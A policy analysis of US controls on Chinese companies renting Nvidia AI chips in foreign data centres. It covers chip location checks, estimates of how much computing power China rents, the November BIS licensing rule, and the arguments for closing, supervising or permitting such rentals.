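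Nvidia's method of estimating a chip's location relies partly on network delay. A server in a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, which sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It could be in Johor or Jakarta, but not in mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary network problems can delay it.

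The test works only if the reply comes from the right chip. Fleet Intelligence can use cryptography to confirm the identity of Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also runs on older Hopper chips, including the H100, but without that confirmation. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot switch off a chip that turns up in the wrong country. A chip that stops reporting might be in China or just broken.

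The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill changed little before congressional leaders cleared it for the annual defence package, according to Eastland.

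In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and the Commerce Department could fix the problem by requiring surprise visits. A larger limitation is that the Act seemingly would not require a security mechanism for chips already abroad until someone reexported or transferred them.

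An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster that tracking was possible. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens the group's objection for its newest chips.

### Metering and classifying the work

Location checks help against smuggling, but they don't catch a Beijing company renting a chip in Johor, because the chip is where it should be. To find a restricted rental, BIS needs to know who each customer is and how much capacity they use. Operators' billing records show how much capacity each customer uses. No rule requires operators to send these records to BIS routinely, but a licence condition could.

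| Tool | Status in December 2026 | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Billing meters | In normal commercial use | Who is behind the account |
| Fleet Intelligence | In use on over 100,000 GPUs; newly compulsory for non-US neoclouds | Who rents the chips |
| Location checks required by law | In a bill before Congress | Who rents the chips |
| Classifying work from machine data | Research | Who the customer is, or whether it disguised the work |
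| Training records made by the chip | Research proposal | Work on chips without the feature |

Fleet Intelligence also measures how busy the GPUs are, how they use memory and how fast data moves between them. Operators use these figures to find faults and save power, but similar data could help show whether a customer is training a model. In 2022, researchers at MIT published data from thousands of labelled jobs on a university cluster, so that others could test programs that identify the type of neural network from such measurements. The users of that cluster had no reason to hide their work, so a program that performs well on their jobs might fail against a customer that disguises its own.

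Yonadav Shavit proposed a more reliable method in 2023. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights during training. Inspectors would later use the developer's training records to repeat parts of the calculation and check the results against the fingerprints. The method would require new chip features and the developer's cooperation, and no regulator uses it.

Even a perfect classifier would have limited use under the November rule, because a restricted company above the threshold needs a licence whether it is training a model or running one. It would help most with the exemption for recommender systems, where BIS has to know whether a customer that claims to be ranking videos is also training a chatbot.

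## Judging the effects and the alternatives

The case for restricting rentals depends heavily on how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, and nobody has counted it. Estimates from 2026 range from about a fifth of China's total to well over a third. Their figures for rented chips are fairly close, and they differ mainly in how many chips China has from other sources.

### How much computing power China rents

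Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with that of an H100. A B200 counts as about two and a half H100s.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that foreign rentals would supply about 24% of China's computing power by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of the rented capacity was in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which summarises a Deutsche Welle article. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reports that IFP expected China's total to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million, and the rented part from about 1 million to 2.8 million. The total includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign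 cloud capacity.

IAPS estimated a larger share from a smaller number of rented chips. It cited reports that China rents 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would add about 60% to China's other computing power and make up about 37% of the total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) based the 670,000 figure on deals that journalists had reported.

King also calculated an upper bound of 9 million H100-equivalents, which covers the whole rental market, whoever the customer is. Chip companies sold about 20 million worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves 16 million, and subtracting what American AI labs use leaves 11 million. King then sorted through the smaller buyers to reach 9 million. King thinks the Chinese part is probably close to 670,000.

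The 24% and 37% estimates differ because they assume different totals for the rest of China's chips. If King's 670,000 is 60% of what China had otherwise, the rest came to only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. IFP's figures imply about 3.5 million. Part of the difference is timing, since IFP's figures are for the end of 2026, after Chinese factories had been adding chips all year. King's implied 1.1 million also looks too small to include many smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at about 660,000 by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). If the rest of China's chips came to 3.5 million, as IFP's figures imply, King's 670,000 would be only 16% of the total.

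ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) used a simulation to estimate how much computing power China rents overseas. It assigned each known overseas cluster a range of possible sizes, added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters, and drew repeatedly from those ranges. The median was about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Someone else at ChinaTalk separately estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need for their work and reached the same figure for China's total, 2.8 million. That is some support for the total, but it doesn't test how much of it China rents.

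| Estimate | Rented (H100-equivalents) | China's other computing power | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, May 2026, lower figure | 670,000 | About 1.1 million | 37% |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | About 1.8 million | 37% |
| IFP, for the end of 2026 | About 1.1 million | About 3.5 million | 24% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 5 million | About 20% |
| IFP, for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million | About 6 million | 31% |

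Between April and November, ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power China rents rose slightly, but the rented share of China's total fell from more than a third to a fifth. The share fell because ChinaTalk used a new model with a much higher estimate of China's own chips. A percentage can therefore mislead if it is quoted without the total.

The rented share of all chips probably understates the importance of rentals for training, because rented chips tend to be newer and to sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of what China can use for frontier work. The delay on long-distance connections seems unlikely to stop Chinese firms from training on them at scale, because the fast connections that training needs are all inside the data centre. In April, ChinaTalk had cited that delay as a reason to doubt that firms could do so. Alibaba and ByteDance were already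 training models in Southeast Asia in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*.

IFP made its forecast before the November rule, so it is a useful guide to what would have happened without the rule. IFP expected rentals to supply about 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents that China would add in 2027. The rule could therefore affect growth in China's computing power more than its existing stock.

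### Three rentals on the record

In December 2025 Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company, Datasection, for access to 15,000 B200s (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Those chips have an aggregate TPP of 540 million, 45 times the November threshold. The price is $80,000 a chip, about twice an illustrative $40,000 for a B200 and its share of the server. The payment also has to cover electricity, the building and financing, but a customer that pays this much has come close to buying the hardware. If the service was running when the rule came out, the February licence deadline applies to Datasection too.

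Tencent's largest reported deal was a lease of 100,000 chips, which Oracle cancelled after US officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk. If the chips were B200s, the lease equalled 250,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of King's estimate for all of China. A single contract can therefore change an estimate based on press reports by that much.

The third case involves Moonshot, a Beijing start-up. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Moonshot later held talks about renting at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe to serve its users. Under one proposal, it would pay 30% to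 50% more upfront than customers from elsewhere.

Press reports and official statements identify only some of the customers. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought, but did not necessarily get, restricted American technology through foreign clouds. It also finds that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. Some of these contracts would run into the 2030s, so a refusal in February could leave an operator with years of income to replace.

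### The first weeks of the rule

Nvidia chips were scarce in China before BIS published anything, partly because Nvidia had already capped its cloud partners' Chinese business. Tom's Hardware reported that in October a rack of B300s sold for $2.8 million in China, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere. That difference is good evidence that Chinese buyers could not get enough Nvidia chips, but the November rule did not cause the shortage.

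Since then, chip sellers have refused some cloud companies with any Chinese clients at all, and two Chinese developers appear to be running late. Reuters reported on 26 November that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due that month, was behind schedule and might slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas capacity. Both accounts, which appear in Lin's Voice of America article *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, come from unnamed people. Because GLM-5.5 was due in November, it was probably already behind schedule when the rule took effect on the 19th.

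American AI companies were also hindering the same two developers. In September Anthropic said it had disrupted efforts by Zhipu, Moonshot and others to train on its models' answers, a practice known as distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that blocking distillation affects smaller updates in the near term, while losing rented chips affects the large training runs behind a new flagship model. The rule's clearest effects should therefore appear in 2027.

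Under another part of the rule, BIS no longer lets chip factories and packaging companies certify for themselves that an advanced chip designed by a Chinese company does not need a licence. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. These pauses concern manufacturing, but they also affect Chinese firms' alternatives to renting. Tom's Hardware expected up to 3.5 million AI chips to be available to China in 2026, about 1 million of them made by factories overseas.

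Operators still have little idea which rentals BIS will approve. BIS issued guidance on 1 December, although law-firm alerts that week did not mention it. Lin says the guidance confirms the February deadline for some existing operators and the promise of case-by-case review, both already in the rule. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year. That looks low, because Malaysia alone has 55 operating data centres and most shipments of advanced chips there now need a licence. If BIS has planned its staffing around that estimate, operators may wait a long time for decisions.

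### How much delay the rule could cause

ChinaTalk tried to measure the rule's benefit by how many months it would delay China in reaching a given amount of computing power. By the end of 2028, every ten percentage points of rented capacity that the rule stops would add a little over a month to this delay.

The six months in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop somewhat more than half of the rentals. Legal scope is only part of that. Suppose the rule covers 95% of the capacity, BIS refuses licences for 80% of what it covers, and 30% of the refused capacity reaches Chinese users through front companies:

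0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 53%

If BIS refused only 40%, the result would be 27%, or about three months. The exemption for recommender systems could reduce it further. ChinaTalk attributes about half the spread in its results to uncertainty over the rule's reach and doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly.

A six-month delay in getting computing power may also set a developer's models back by less than six months. According to ServerNews, IFP says the United States has about sixteen times China's computing power for training, but the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. IFP attributes much of that catching up to distillation, in which a developer's model learns from a rival model's answers and so needs less computing power to get close to it.

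### Closing remote access

David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, argued for closing the gap before the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) argued that when a Chinese company rents a chip, the chip stays abroad but China gets most of the strategic benefit. He urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act along with bills on chip sales, smuggling and chipmaking equipment. IFP and Anthropic also want tighter limits on foreign cloud access. Anthropic warns that Chinese firms could catch up with the frontier by 2028 if policymakers leave such loopholes open. Anthropic competes with those firms, so it would gain commercially from the limits.

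The argument is that policy should treat renting chips like buying them. Washington bars Chinese companies from buying Blackwell chips because of what they could do with them, and they can do the same things with Blackwells rented in Johor, Malaysia. Feith also notes that managers at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have described the shortage of advanced chips as a major constraint. If computing power is what China lacks most, it makes little sense to rent it to Chinese companies.

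Critics reply that restrictions speed up China's own chip industry. Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones without comparable American controls, and that relaxing controls on chips "would subsidize" its progress in that industry. These examples are good evidence that Beijing pursues self-reliance whether or not Americans are willing to sell, but they don't show that controls have no additional effect. A company that can no longer rent Nvidia chips has more reason to put up with Huawei's software.

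The better answer to the critics is that Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's. Even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its total computing power would be only 4% and then 2% of Nvidia's, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. But Huawei does not have to match Nvidia's worldwide output to replace what China rents. By ChinaTalk's conversion, one of Huawei's recent chips equals between a third and three-quarters of an H100, depending on the model, so four million would supply roughly 1.3 to 3.1 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range is more than all the rentals that IFP forecast for 2027.

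CFR calls its assumption very aggressive, though Tom's Hardware expects 1.6 million chips from Huawei in 2026, which is not far below it. Chinese demand in 2026 was well over 5 million chips, against a supply of at most 3.5 million, so a developer that loses its rented Nvidia cluster will have to compete for Huawei's output with the buyers already waiting for it. Analysts who spoke to Lin thought Huawei's systems might partly fill the gap by 2027, after a period in which Chinese models fall further behind.

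### Permitting rentals under supervision

The main argument for supervision, which underlies Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal for customer checks, is that a rental is easier to control than an exported chip. Supervising rentals also gives officials information. In April, ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their computing power served firms headquartered in China, and none would answer. The article called for mandatory customer identification so that the government would at least know. In the Hindustan Times, Fedasiuk welcomed the November rule because it "opens up to scrutiny" a route that Chinese labs already used, but added that everything would depend on enforcement.

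Supporters also hope that renting keeps Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. Engineers who write their programs for Nvidia's chips would need time to move to Huawei's, and Washington could exploit that delay in a crisis. Each use would weaken this advantage, because a company that has lost access to rented chips once will prepare for the next time. The Chinese government has already told firms to find alternatives to Nvidia.

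Cutting off a customer is effective only while its computing job is still running. If a developer in Beijing trains a model in ten weeks and downloads the weights, ending its contract in the eleventh week achieves very little. Supervision is better suited to a service that runs all year, because users lose access the day the provider shuts off the chips. A licensing policy could therefore treat long-running inference more leniently than a large training run, although providers would have to tell the two apart.

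An operator such as DayOne, which gets most of its revenue from one customer, could lose most of its business by reporting that customer for a breach. Tom's Hardware quotes a Singapore-based group as finding it "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US". Officials would therefore need their own access to usage records, and probably the power to suspend a customer without waiting for the operator.

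They would also need staff to read the records. *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026) supports a proposed $215 million increase in the BIS budget, or about 90%. Without more staff, case-by-case review could take so long that every applicant is in effect refused, or become so hasty that every applicant is approved.

BIS could use the November rule either to close off access or to supervise it. The rule requires a licence but doesn't list acceptable uses, so BIS could refuse nearly every application from a Chinese developer or approve most of them with caps and monthly usage reports. Companies may not know which policy applies until BIS issues its first decisions.

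### Leaving rentals largely free

Flynn, a senior vice president at the Information Technology Industry Council, testified at the same hearing as Feith. The council represents 80 companies, including chipmakers, cloud providers and AI labs. His written testimony does not mention remote access or RASA, so he should not be described as an advocate of unrestricted rentals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that American leadership benefits when Chinese firms use his company's chips, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push*, but his argument too is mainly about sales. Together, their arguments still make a reasonable case for light regulation of rentals.

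Flynn argues that when the United States imposes broad controls alone, foreign competitors take over the business, so American companies lose customers and the controls work badly. About three-quarters of the American chip industry's sales in 2023 were abroad, and companies spend much of that revenue on research at home. He adds that slow licensing, or even the fear of it, makes foreign buyers doubt American suppliers. The European Union, for example, is considering how far to reduce its reliance on foreign clouds, partly out of fear that Washington could switch them off. A Japanese or Malaysian operator that must ask BIS before serving a domestic customer has a new reason to share that fear.

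His best example of failure is chipmaking equipment, where Dutch and Japanese firms sell China machines that American firms may not. The comparison with AI chips is weaker because American companies design nearly all the leading chips that cloud companies rent out, and the November rule applies to those chips in anyone's data centre. A Japanese cloud company can therefore take over business that an American one has to refuse only if it finds other chips.

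In June 2026, Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad, yet they were already shifting to domestic ones. This weakens the claim that controls on rentals drive customers to Chinese chips. Chinese technology executives told Bloomberg Intelligence that month that they expected to put 46% of their spending on AI accelerators into local chips over the next year, up from 30%, The Business Times reports. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that domestic products would take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market that year. Beijing's orders to buy local and the American limits on sales are enough to explain both figures.

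Renting chips abroad may have kept the most demanding work on American chips, though. When Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies moved more of their training to data centres abroad, according to the Financial Times report in Techzine. They could have moved it to Huawei's chips but mostly chose not to. Their choice suggests both that rented chips were holding back a switch to domestic ones, which supports allowing rentals, and that Chinese developers found the domestic chips a poor substitute, which supports ending them.

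### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be the hardware used to train the next Chinese flagship models. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024, more than 90% were trained on Western chips. If Moonshot or Alibaba trained a model on Huawei chips in 2027 and stayed about six months behind the American frontier, the case for leaving rentals unrestricted would become much stronger. If the models lagged by a year, or the developers kept using smuggled Nvidia chips, Feith's side would have the stronger argument.

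Developers may not be truthful about their hardware. A Chinese company has reason to say it trained on Huawei chips, because that pleases its government and admitting to using Nvidia's Blackwell chips risks trouble. Outsiders have begun to look for traces of the hardware in the models. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs, according to ChinaTalk. Independent researchers would have to confirm the method before anyone relied on it to judge a policy.

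Comparing developers would help separate the effects of the rule from those of Beijing's buy-local policy, which applies to all of them. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on overseas data centres. If these two fall behind Chinese rivals that train mostly at home, the rule is a likely cause. If all the developers slow down, distillation limits or the shortage of domestic chips would explain it better. Before the rule, Morgan Stanley expected China's self-sufficiency in AI chips to rise from 42% in 2025 to 70% by the end of the decade, according to The Business Times. A much faster rise would suggest that the new controls had contributed to it.

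A move by Chinese labs to data centres in the United States would be harder to interpret. ChinaTalk asks whether they will now rent in Virginia, which the rule does not cover, and expects BIS to clarify the point. Such a move would count against the claim that controls send customers to Huawei, because the labs would be paying to keep using Nvidia chips. It would also mean that the rule had taken business from Malaysia without reducing China's access to computing power. Supporters of supervision might welcome having these customers within reach of American courts, but only if providers had to identify them. At present nobody outside the cloud companies could measure the move.

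Licensing decisions will test supervision more directly. BIS would provide some evidence that supervision works if it approved some rentals with conditions, discovered a breach from the usage reports, and stopped it before the training run ended. There would be little reason to trust the conditions if BIS kept learning about breaches from newspapers, the source of much of what the public knows about Megaspeed.

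The burden on allies should be visible in Johor, Malaysia. By ChinaTalk's count, sites with probably Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. If BIS refuses those tenants and other customers take the machines within a few months, operators will lose little more than some income. If the machines instead stand idle, or operators sell them at a loss to American cloud companies, Malaysia will bear much of the cost of an American policy.
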